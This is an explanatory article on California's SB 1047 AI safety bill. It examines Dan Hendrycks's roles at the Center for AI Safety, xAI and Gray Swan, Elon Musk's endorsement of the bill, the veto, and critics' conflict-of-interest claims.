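# Dan Hendrycks, xAI and Elon Musk's Endorsement of SB 1047

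## The bill, its sponsor and Hendrycks's post at xAI

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who founded and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI and supports other researchers who do. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the companies building the largest AI models. Hendrycks was also advising one such company, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Musk endorsed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then, opponents had begun to question whether Hendrycks's company ties conflicted with his advocacy.

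### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, applied to companies that train AI models or rent out the computing power for it, but not to businesses that merely use AI. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a summary of the final text by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists two ways a model could become a "covered model". A developer could train it using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tune (further train) an existing covered model using 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Publicly available models were just below the threshold in September 2024, so the duties would have fallen on the few companies able to pay for the next generation of models.

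Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut down every copy under its control, secure the model against misuse and tampering, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and comparable destruction by a model acting with little human oversight. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request.

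According to the official digest, which the news organisation CalMatters reproduces in *SB 1047* (2024), the bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required them to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, within 72 hours according to Gibson Dunn, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Developers could not silence or punish employees who took concerns to the state.

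Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only if a violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or had created an imminent risk to public safety. The bill capped some civil penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, often contrasted it with ordinary tort law, under which anyone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer.

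Earlier versions of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The perjury provision led to the claim that the bill would send startup founders to prison. Amendments in August 2024 removed both provisions. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the AI company Anthropic had objected to the regulator, and that the state's budget deficit was another reason to drop it.

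### From introduction to veto

Wiener published an outline, known as an intent bill, in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), a copy of the legislature's voting record, shows that the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1 on 2 July. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August.

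The bill was more contested outside the chamber than in the lopsided early votes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, OpenAI, the main technology trade associations and Representative Nancy Pelosi all opposed it. They objected mainly that it held developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that this would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the service workers' union SEIU and a number of small AI companies.

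Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it sorted models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Newsom turned instead to a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and AI founder who had campaigned against the bill. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building "an extremely powerful technology" with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. An override was unlikely, since by Wiener's reckoning the legislature had not overridden a governor in almost half a century.

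### The Action Fund

In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by helping the legislator develop the text and win support for it, though the organisation has no vote. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

CAIS could not easily have done this itself. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and federal law allows such charities only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax. Many American charities therefore also have a legally separate 501(c)(4).

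In the spring of 2024, Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that CAIS had been receiving inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and wanted a vehicle for more direct policy work. Wiener then published his intent bill and asked the Action Fund and the other two groups to help turn it into detailed legislation. Calvin said the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested wording, but Wiener and his legislative director decided what went in. His timeline fits the Action Fund's tax filing, which dates its formation to July 2023, two months before the intent bill.

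Critics thought the Action Fund had a larger role. Brandon Gorrell of the online outlet Pirate Wires (2024) said it had written the bill "in all but name". He relied on Calvin's account and Hendrycks's evident command of the text, which show close involvement but not authorship. Calvin worked for a sponsor and had good reason to stress Wiener's control, but the senator's conduct at the July committee hearing tends to support him. Wiener answered nearly all the questions himself and said he had turned down requests for a licensing system and for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for any harm whether or not it had been careless. Most likely, the Action Fund supplied much of the bill's technical content and Wiener decided what to keep. It is unknown how much of that content came from Hendrycks personally, and neither Calvin nor Gorrell attributes a particular clause to him.

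The Action Fund's filing for 2023, as reproduced by the nonprofit database Intellispect, lists Hendrycks as president, an officer and a trustee, working five hours a week for no pay. Varun Krovi, the director, worked full time and earned $80,208. The organisation had two employees and revenue of $718,870. The filing covers only 2023, so it does not prove that Hendrycks was still president during the 2024 campaign. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, the tax authorities received the filing on 15 November 2024, about six weeks after the veto, so it was of little use to anyone following the campaign.

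### Hendrycks's public case for the bill

Shortly after Wiener introduced SB 1047, Hendrycks posted a long thread explaining and defending its provisions. The thread linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their legislators. He also told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", and that it would turn safety testing that companies already did under a presidential order into law that a later president could not rescind (cited in Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

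His most formal appearance was before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July 2024. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener introduces him as the director of the Center for AI Safety, "one of our sponsors". The sponsor was actually the Action Fund, which Hendrycks went on to call "our sister organization" without mentioning any position of his own there. He cited his research as his credentials: a mathematical function used inside ChatGPT, several widely used tests of AI capability, and a test for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction that he had built with the company Scale AI. He told the members that technical work was not enough and that the bill would give companies "powerful incentives" to put safety first.

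Later in the hearing, Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the bill's opponents whether the state should rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. Wiener referred the question to Hendrycks, who answered that such promises were unreliable. He said that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded responsible AI teams and that safety staff were leaving OpenAI. He did not mention that all three companies competed with xAI. The examples were well known and apt, and he needed no ulterior motive to choose them, but a legislator who knew of his post at xAI might have weighed them somewhat differently.

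No member asked either side about company ties. Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who testified against the bill, named four companies he had co-founded, three of which sold AI products, but he offered them more as proof of expertise than as a disclosure. Witnesses had about two minutes each, and Hendrycks's post at xAI was public knowledge, so his silence about it is weak evidence of concealment. Two weeks later, Goldman introduced him in *Fortune* as an xAI adviser.

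### The post at xAI

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and the press reported Hendrycks's appointment the same month. CAIS was open about the appointment, and its website links to Peters and Roth's (2023) report, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*.

A profile in TIME describes how xAI recruited Hendrycks. In 2021, while still a doctoral student at Berkeley, he predicted on an online forum that Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. The forecast was correct, and it shows that he had been thinking about Musk's intentions for some time, though not that the two men were in contact. When reports of a new Musk venture appeared in 2023, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, warned that another competitor would probably leave AI developers with less time for safety. Hendrycks then wrote to Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company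 would approach safety, and this exchange led to his recruitment. He met Musk only late in the process. At their first meeting, he raised the danger of competition, and he said Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

Musk sympathized with Hendrycks's cause and had helped the center before Hendrycks took the advisory post at xAI. VentureBeat credited Musk with a key role in persuading AI leaders to sign the CAIS statement of May 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

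Hendrycks told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and held no equity in xAI, to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's biography on the website of a Singapore AI conference, repeats both points and adds that he held the role "independently". Neither source is a company document, and the biography probably also relies on Hendrycks's own account, since conference biographies usually come from their subjects. Still, the account stayed the same for nearly two years.

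Hendrycks's duties as an adviser are much vaguer. TIME describes the job as advising on how to make xAI's systems as safe as they can be, and mentions no power over what the company trained or released. Hendrycks expected xAI to become a "top-tier" developer whether or not he joined, and preferred to advise it from the inside. He also said he hoped governments would deal with the competitive pressure that worried him most. A law binding every large developer at once would ease some of that pressure, so his support for SB 1047 can be explained without a financial motive.

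### Stake and access

A post like this can matter to a political campaign in two quite different ways, which the argument over Hendrycks has often run together.

One is a financial stake. An adviser who owns shares in a company, or draws a real salary from it, gains or loses with the laws that govern it, so his audience has reason to discount what he says about them. On the terms Hendrycks described, he had no such stake in xAI. It is not even clear whether a stake would have given him reason to support the bill or to oppose it. A top-tier xAI would have had to write the protocols and pay for the audits like everyone else, but it might have welcomed the burden if it expected to cope better than its rivals. Hendrycks did have something to gain or lose through Gray Swan AI, the security company he co-founded.

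The other is access. An adviser can put a case to a powerful person who would not otherwise hear it, or not from someone he trusts. Giving up equity does not reduce that access. It can change the behaviour of the person he advises, but it does not necessarily corrupt the adviser's own judgement, since he may be pressing a view he held long before he took the job. Musk, with his fame and his own AI company, was about as valuable a supporter as the bill could find.

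Share registers and pay records can establish whether someone has a financial stake, but showing that access made a difference would require evidence that Hendrycks raised the bill with Musk and that Musk would otherwise have stayed silent or opposed it. The advisory post shows only that Hendrycks was in a position to ask Musk to support it.

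## Musk's endorsement in August 2024

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on X on the afternoon of 26 August 2024, five days before California's legislative session ended. He conceded that the decision was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but wrote, "I think California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill." According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, his reason was that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, just as society regulates any other technology that is "a potential risk to the public".

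Musk hedged the endorsement with "probably" and "all things considered", and he did not say which parts of the bill he liked or disliked. In follow-up posts, which appear in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024), he called his support a "bitter pill", said he was "just being consistent", and noted that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". Musk had pledged to leave California, but the bill would have applied to xAI anyway, according to the news report *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024).

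Musk was an unlikely ally for Wiener, as the two had recently clashed over legislation on whether schools should tell parents that a child has changed gender identity. None of the posts that reporters quoted mentioned Hendrycks or the Center for AI Safety.

### Where the other AI companies stood

Most of Musk's competitors opposed the bill. OpenAI had come out against it the week before, warning that it could "stifle innovation" (Axios, *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, 2024). Meta and Google had written to lawmakers earlier in the summer. Meta said the bill would deter AI innovation in California, and Google said it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters (2024).

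Anthropic's position was closest to Musk's. The company had objected to earlier versions and proposed amendments, several of which Wiener adopted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous to us". Both men gave lukewarm support within days of each other, but Amodei wrote as head of his company to the governor who would sign or veto the bill, while Musk posted publicly under his own name.

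xAI itself seems never to have taken a position on SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tracks what AI companies say about safety laws. Its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists only one item for xAI, Musk's post supporting the bill. The institute could have missed a letter from xAI to the legislature, but a letter of support from a leading developer would have been news. Accounts that count xAI among the bill's supporters are probably treating Musk's post as the company's view. Some current or former xAI staff did sign a letter to Newsom supporting the bill on 9 September, as did people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* counts at least 113 signatories.

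### Whether the bill would have bound xAI

When Musk wrote that the bill affected xAI, it affected the company's plans but did not yet cover its products. The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Grok 2, xAI's newest model at the time, took 3.0 × 10^25 operations to train, or 30% of the computing threshold. It estimates that the next model, Grok 3, took 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold.

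Epoch's list does not include the cost of training either model, but a rough calculation is possible. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the period, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per hour. Grok 2 would then have taken about 21 million chip-hours and Grok 3 about 320 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the comparison is as follows.

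| | Training operations | Relative to 10^26 | Rough training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 0.3 times | $42 million |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 times | $640 million |

Grok 2 fails both tests. Grok 3 passes them, and would still do so if the chips had cost half as much. The estimates of computing power are also uncertain, and in its work on the later Grok 4, Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. But Grok 3 would fall below the threshold only if Epoch's figure were more than four times too high.

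Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 operations. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, so Musk's own company, xAI, would probably have been the first with a covered model on the market. xAI must have done much of the training before that date, which might have exempted it from some of the duties that applied before training began. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the duty to report safety incidents would still have applied.

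The day after Musk's post, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024 and had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Musk therefore had practical grounds for saying that the bill affected xAI.

### Why Musk may have supported it

The simplest explanation is Musk's own, that he had long supported regulating AI. He had warned about AI for years, urged American state governors to regulate it in 2017, and signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His claim to have advocated regulation for twenty years is hard to verify, but his concern predated August 2024. A general belief in regulation does not explain why he chose this bill, though, or why he waited until the last week of the session when Wiener had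 introduced it in February. The mid-August amendments may have made the bill easier to support, but Musk did not mention them.

His feud with OpenAI fits the timing better. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and by August 2024 had sued the company twice. OpenAI had come out against SB 1047 only days before Musk endorsed it, which looked awkward for a company that had called for AI regulation. By supporting the bill, Musk could present himself as the more responsible developer. Yet he did not mention OpenAI in the quoted posts, and the bill gave him little advantage over it. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 2 were about the same size, so both companies were one generation of models away from the same obligations. Rivalry may have made the decision more pleasant, but there is no direct evidence that Musk endorsed the bill because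 of it.

The case for a commercial motive is weaker. xAI might have gained if smaller competitors had struggled to comply, but the bill exempted almost all of them and held xAI to the same rules as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those companies could afford to comply at least as easily as xAI, yet they fought the bill. If Musk had wanted only to protect xAI's business, he could have kept quiet and let them oppose it.

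The remaining possible explanation is that Hendrycks influenced Musk. He had advised xAI for about a year, his organisation's lobbying arm was sponsoring the bill, and he and Musk had agreed about the dangers of an AI race when they first met. He very probably raised SB 1047 with someone at the company. His influence would also help explain why Musk supported this particular bill, which a general belief in regulation does not. One supporter of the bill, writing about the campaign after the veto, guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's post.

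There appears to be no first-hand account of how the post came about from Hendrycks, Musk, Wiener or the Action Fund's staff. Business Insider asked Musk's representatives for comment but had received no reply when it published. The timing fits more than one explanation. Hendrycks may have persuaded Musk to speak when it would count most, or Musk may have ignored the bill for six months, despite having one of its chief advocates as an adviser, and then made up his own mind when OpenAI's opposition put it in the news.

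Musk already favoured some regulation of AI, and Hendrycks probably made him better informed about SB 1047 and more willing to trust it. Both factors most likely contributed to his endorsement, but it is not known whether Musk would have stayed silent without Hendrycks.

### Effect on the votes and the veto

Supporters valued Musk's endorsement mainly as an answer to the charge that SB 1047 was hostile to progress. Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders had warned in a letter that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Musk built rockets and electric cars and was racing to build AI, so opponents could hardly call him an enemy of technology or dismiss him as a Democrat who liked regulation.

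It is harder to show that Musk changed any votes. The Assembly took up the bill two days after his post and passed it 48 to 16, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A bill needs 41 votes from the Assembly's 80 members. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) initially reported a count of 41 to 9, which would have meant a single vote could have decided the outcome, but members can add their votes after the presiding officer announces the result. The bill had also passed both of its Assembly policy committees easily, long before Musk said anything about it.

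Only one senator voted against the bill in May, but nine voted against the amended version on 29 August, even though Wiener had since weakened it and Musk had endorsed it. The lobbying against the bill seems to have influenced senators more than Musk's posts did. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024), while Musk's known contribution was a handful of posts.

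The decision then passed to Newsom, who vetoed the bill. There is no sign that Musk's support influenced him. Newsom's main objection was to the bill's focus on large models, but he also raised the danger of curtailing innovation, a criticism that supporters had hoped Musk would help them answer. The endorsement gave the campaign publicity and a useful argument in its last month, but the bill would probably have reached Newsom's desk without it.

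### Musk and xAI after the veto

Wiener tried again the following year with SB 53, a narrower transparency bill that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). This time Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the California State Assembly's analysis listed it as a frontier developer in support. xAI took no public position. By then Grok 3 had crossed the threshold, so xAI faced real costs from regulation, and its silence makes the commercial explanation a little more plausible than it was in 2024.

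Musk's silence on SB 53 is also compatible with Hendrycks having played a large role in the 2024 endorsement. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53. If Musk endorsed SB 1047 because Hendrycks vouched for it, he had less reason to support a bill that Hendrycks's organisation did not sponsor. This is speculative, since the silence could have many causes.

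The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to early June 2026, found no public stance from xAI on New York's RAISE Act, a state bill on advanced AI similar to SB 1047, or on proposals for federal law to override state AI rules. It also found none on Illinois's SB 315, which requires AI developers to have outsiders audit their safety practices, much as SB 1047 would have done.

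On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that Newsom had signed the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that it violated the company's constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

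In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by automated systems. It argued that the law forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The US Justice Department moved to join the case against the state, and in May Colorado's governor signed a much narrower law to replace it.

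Neither lawsuit contradicts the endorsement of SB 1047 outright. AB 2013 is about where training data comes from and the Colorado law was about bias, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure. Someone can consistently want the state to deal with catastrophic risks but not these other issues. But SB 1047 would also have required xAI to publish information about its models, with trade secrets redacted, and the company's hostility to AB 2013 suggests that it would have been uncomfortable complying with the law Musk endorsed.

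xAI did accept some government scrutiny of dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the federal government test new models before release, as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported. This was a voluntary arrangement, which a company can leave more easily than it can escape a statute.

By 2026, Musk had become much warier of regulators. *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that he complained in September that Europe's rules were greatly slowing the development of AI. In an interview with *The Economist* that July, he still supported checks on the most advanced models before release, but he wanted rival companies to do them. Companies would give one another a week or two of early access, and the government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem that went unaddressed. *Musk says frontier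 AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that he doubted officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release. In 2024, Hendrycks had told California legislators that voluntary promises from AI companies were unreliable.

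## Critics' questions about xAI and Gray Swan

Hendrycks's critics complained that an adviser to xAI should not help write rules for xAI's competitors, and that he had co-founded a company, Gray Swan AI, that might profit from SB 1047. Hendrycks advised xAI openly and said he owned none of it, but he owned part of Gray Swan, which stayed out of public view until July 2024.

### The xAI complaint

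*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) reported that people connected to Musk were backing SB 1047. The news site Semafor published it on 5 June 2024, almost three months before Musk endorsed the bill. Quach wrote that Hendrycks, whom she called one of the bill's chief backers, advised xAI, and that Musk had donated millions to the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill.

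Quach's article was mainly about Donald Trump. Supporters of the bill feared that Trump would scrap President Biden's executive order on AI if he won the election, and Musk had discussed an advisory role in a second Trump administration. Hendrycks, speaking as director of the Center for AI Safety, called AI risk a bipartisan issue, but said that if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety, "it maybe makes sense not to ally with" him. Musk later supported Trump's campaign, as Fortune (2024) reported that November, so Hendrycks was hardly repeating Musk's position. Quach also noted that the center had received millions from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, which makes it harder to argue that the center serves Musk.

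Quach did not accuse Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, and no prominent critic seems to have done so over xAI. The most explicit complaints came after the veto, from anonymous readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. One wrote that Musk's company was in Texas and his enemies were in California, so a California law would hurt his competitors. Another thought xAI was behind the leading developers and would gain from anything that slowed the whole field. Both were attacking Musk, and neither explained how Hendrycks might have helped him.

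The critics could have made a stronger argument, which is that the details of a law can favour one competitor over another. Someone has to choose how large a model must be before the law applies, when the duties begin and how to count the cost of training. An adviser to xAI might know how large its next model would be and which duties it would find expensive. Even if he owned no shares, he might then favour the company without meaning to, because he wanted it to keep listening to him or thought it more responsible than its rivals.

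The bill's rules for regulators reflected a similar concern. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), members of a new Board of Frontier Models could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated or take an incompatible job, "whether gainful or not". The rule did not apply to people who helped draft the bill, but it suggests that lawmakers thought an unpaid post could also create a conflict.

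Hendrycks had only a symbolic salary and no equity, but this does not answer the worry about loyalty. More importantly, the bill could have bound xAI as well, and being in Texas would not have exempted the company. Gibson Dunn found nothing in the text that required a developer to be in California, or a model to be trained or offered there. The firm thought this might expose the bill to a constitutional challenge, but most of xAI's staff worked in Palo Alto anyway.

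There is also no sign that anyone tailored the computing threshold to suit xAI. As Gibson Dunn pointed out, it matched the one in Biden's executive order. It would have been a poor way for Hendrycks to spare xAI, since the company would probably have been the first to cross it.

The bill might even have protected Hendrycks if he had reported xAI to the Attorney General for breaking the law. Its whistleblower rules barred retaliation against employees, and also against contractors and "unpaid advisors" who worked on the risk of critical harm. An adviser trying to please xAI would have had little reason to want that provision. The evidence does not support the charge that he shaped the bill to suit the company.

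### The case against him over Gray Swan

Gray Swan AI launched publicly on 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047. On 19 July, Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires argued in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024) that the company gave Hendrycks a significant potential conflict of interest. One copy of the article is dated 19 June, which must be wrong because the article mentions Hendrycks's testimony of 2 July.

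Gorrell argued that Hendrycks, as a co-founder of Gray Swan, could make money if the bill increased demand for the company's products. The bill required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors, who would need evidence that the developers had tested their models. Gray Swan's testing tool, Shade, could help provide this evidence. Its other product was Cygnet, a language model designed to resist misuse. Hendrycks had also promoted the bill in public, and Gorrell believed that he had been deeply involved in writing it.

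Gorrell worried about power as well as money. If Gray Swan's tests became the accepted way to show that a model was safe, Hendrycks would influence how companies complied with a law he had helped to write. Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government to work on safeguards and measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Gorrell thought this put the company in a good position to promote a similar law in Britain and profit from it too.

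Hendrycks had started answering such criticism the day after the launch. He compared the bill's audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC, saying the auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" rather than "was your testing good enough?" He also said that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the audits SB 1047 required, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such work.

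Gorrell called these replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He objected that Gray Swan's website described Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a bigger role than "advisor" suggests, and that a company with no plan to offer audits could still start offering them later. He argued most convincingly that Gray Swan could benefit without becoming an auditor. An auditor like PwC would rely on data from a tool like Shade, and developers might want to include Gray Swan's services in the safety protocols that the bill required.

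### What the auditors would have checked

The bill's audit requirement changed several times over the summer, and its history weakens Gorrell's suspicion that Hendrycks put it there to benefit Gray Swan. Before mid-June, the bill mentioned audits "through third parties as appropriate" but did not require yearly ones. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the committee itself proposed mandatory outside audits, in amendments it considered on 18 June. The sponsors may have suggested the idea, but there is no evidence that they did.

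The same amendments removed a passage closer to Gray Swan's business. Under the earlier text, developers' testing had to include modifications made by "third-party experts" trying to demonstrate a model's dangerous abilities, which is close to what a company that tests AI models for weaknesses might sell. The version before the committee's changes therefore offers some support for Gorrell's argument, though he did not mention the passage.

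The official digests that CalMatters reproduces, together with the bill texts, show how the audit requirement developed.

| Version | When audits began | What the developer needed | The state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| June committee text | 2028 | A certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor | Accredit auditors |
| July text | 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance with the bill | Issue guidance on good auditing |
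| Final text | 2026 | A yearly audit of compliance with the developer's safety duties | Issue binding rules for audits |

Gorrell originally wrote that the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, could designate auditors. Pirate Wires later corrected this. Gorrell may have been using the June version of the bill, in which the regulator would have accredited auditors. The correction matters because a state-approved list of auditors would have made it easier for a few favoured companies to dominate the market.

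Hendrycks's comparison with PwC was only partly right. The final text did require something like an ordinary compliance audit. An auditor would review a developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance, and report any violations. The developer had to write its safety protocol clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

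But the auditor also had to check compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, and those duties went beyond following a protocol. A developer had to take "reasonable care" in testing whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and in putting safeguards in place. If a developer promised to ask its model fifty questions about chemical weapons and did so, it would pass on Hendrycks's account. Under the final text, an auditor would also have to consider whether fifty questions were enough to count as reasonable care, which is at least partly a question about whether the testing was good enough.

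The final text came more than a month after Hendrycks made the comparison, but the July version does not seem to have been narrower. Its digest described an audit of compliance with "the requirements of the bill", which already included duties to test models and reduce risks. Hendrycks was probably describing how he expected auditors to work in practice, and he understated what the law would have allowed them to ask.

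Gray Swan would not necessarily have conducted the audits. The bill required an independent auditor, and a company that had supplied a developer's tests could hardly assess them independently. Gray Swan had already built its tools, and would probably have had to choose between selling them to a given developer and auditing that developer.

Demand for those tools would have come mainly from the duty to test, so it would have existed even without audits. Gorrell was therefore right that Hendrycks could benefit without Gray Swan auditing anyone. But the likely gain is easy to exaggerate, because only a few rich developers would have had to comply with the bill, and they could have done their own testing. Wiener told the July hearing that all the large labs had already promised to carry out safety evaluations. Still, one or two contracts with these companies could have meant a lot to a new startup.

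Gorrell's fear that Hendrycks would gain "enormous power" over AI is less convincing. Under the final text, a state agency would have written the rules for audits, and developers would have had to consider "industry best practices" and guidance from federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A popular testing tool could influence industry practices, but Gray Swan had only just launched, and the bill gave its methods no special status.

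### The divestment and the $20 million

Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July, six days after Gorrell's article, with an unsigned statement. It announced that Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company took no position on SB 1047, and said it was not an auditing company, would not become one, and would not design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements.

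The promise about audits addressed the weaker part of Gorrell's argument. Gray Swan did not promise to refuse business from developers covered by the bill, and such a promise would have been odd because it wanted to sell to AI developers of every size. The divestment dealt with that problem better, because Hendrycks would no longer share in the profits. The statement announced the decision to divest but not when he would transfer the shares, who would receive them or whether he would be paid for them.

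In a post about the campaign after the veto, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" after trolls used it to discredit his lobbying. Readers questioned this, and Alexander corrected it in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake had been worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

The figure therefore comes from Hendrycks's own account, through a sympathetic writer, and it is unclear when xAI made the offer or how anyone valued the shares. Well before the Gray Swan dispute, Hendrycks told TIME that he held no xAI equity, so he probably did not refuse the shares because of Gorrell's article. If his account is accurate, he gave up far more money over xAI, which critics had said little about, than over Gray Swan.

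Alexander was also unfair to call the critics trolls. Gorrell overstated some of his case, but Hendrycks did own part of a company that could have gained from a bill he was promoting. One reader complained that Hendrycks had been "caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then gave up the stake. The timing supports the second part, since Hendrycks had presumably known about his stake throughout the campaign and announced that he would give it up only after others had called it a conflict.

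The remark about the cookie jar implies that Hendrycks was trying to enrich himself, which is much harder to believe. He had warned about the dangers of AI long before Gray Swan launched, and when he had to choose between his stake in the company and campaigning for the bill, he gave up the stake. Someone who supported the bill mainly for money would more likely have kept the shares and let others lobby.

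The divestment came more than a month before the final votes and before the August amendments, which moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. If the transfer went ahead as announced, Hendrycks did not stand to profit from the earlier audits.

In the months before July, while lawmakers were shaping the bill, Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, which had not yet launched. CalMatters' transcript shows that he did not mention the company at the 2 July hearing. This is more serious than his silence about xAI, because legislators could easily have looked up his post there but would have struggled to discover his stake in Gray Swan. Startups often have commercial reasons for secrecy, but he could have given up his shares before testifying or told Wiener about them privately. It is not known whether he told Wiener.

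Hendrycks remained an adviser to Gray Swan after he divested, so he could still want the company to succeed and favour its approach to safety. This conflict is much weaker than owning shares and is common among researchers who help to write policy, but legislators would still have had reason to ask about it.

### The opponents' interests

Many of the bill's opponents also had money at stake. At the July hearing, one lobbyist said she represented Andreessen Horowitz, and others spoke for trade associations. It was clear without a separate disclosure why investors and AI companies might dislike a law regulating AI companies.

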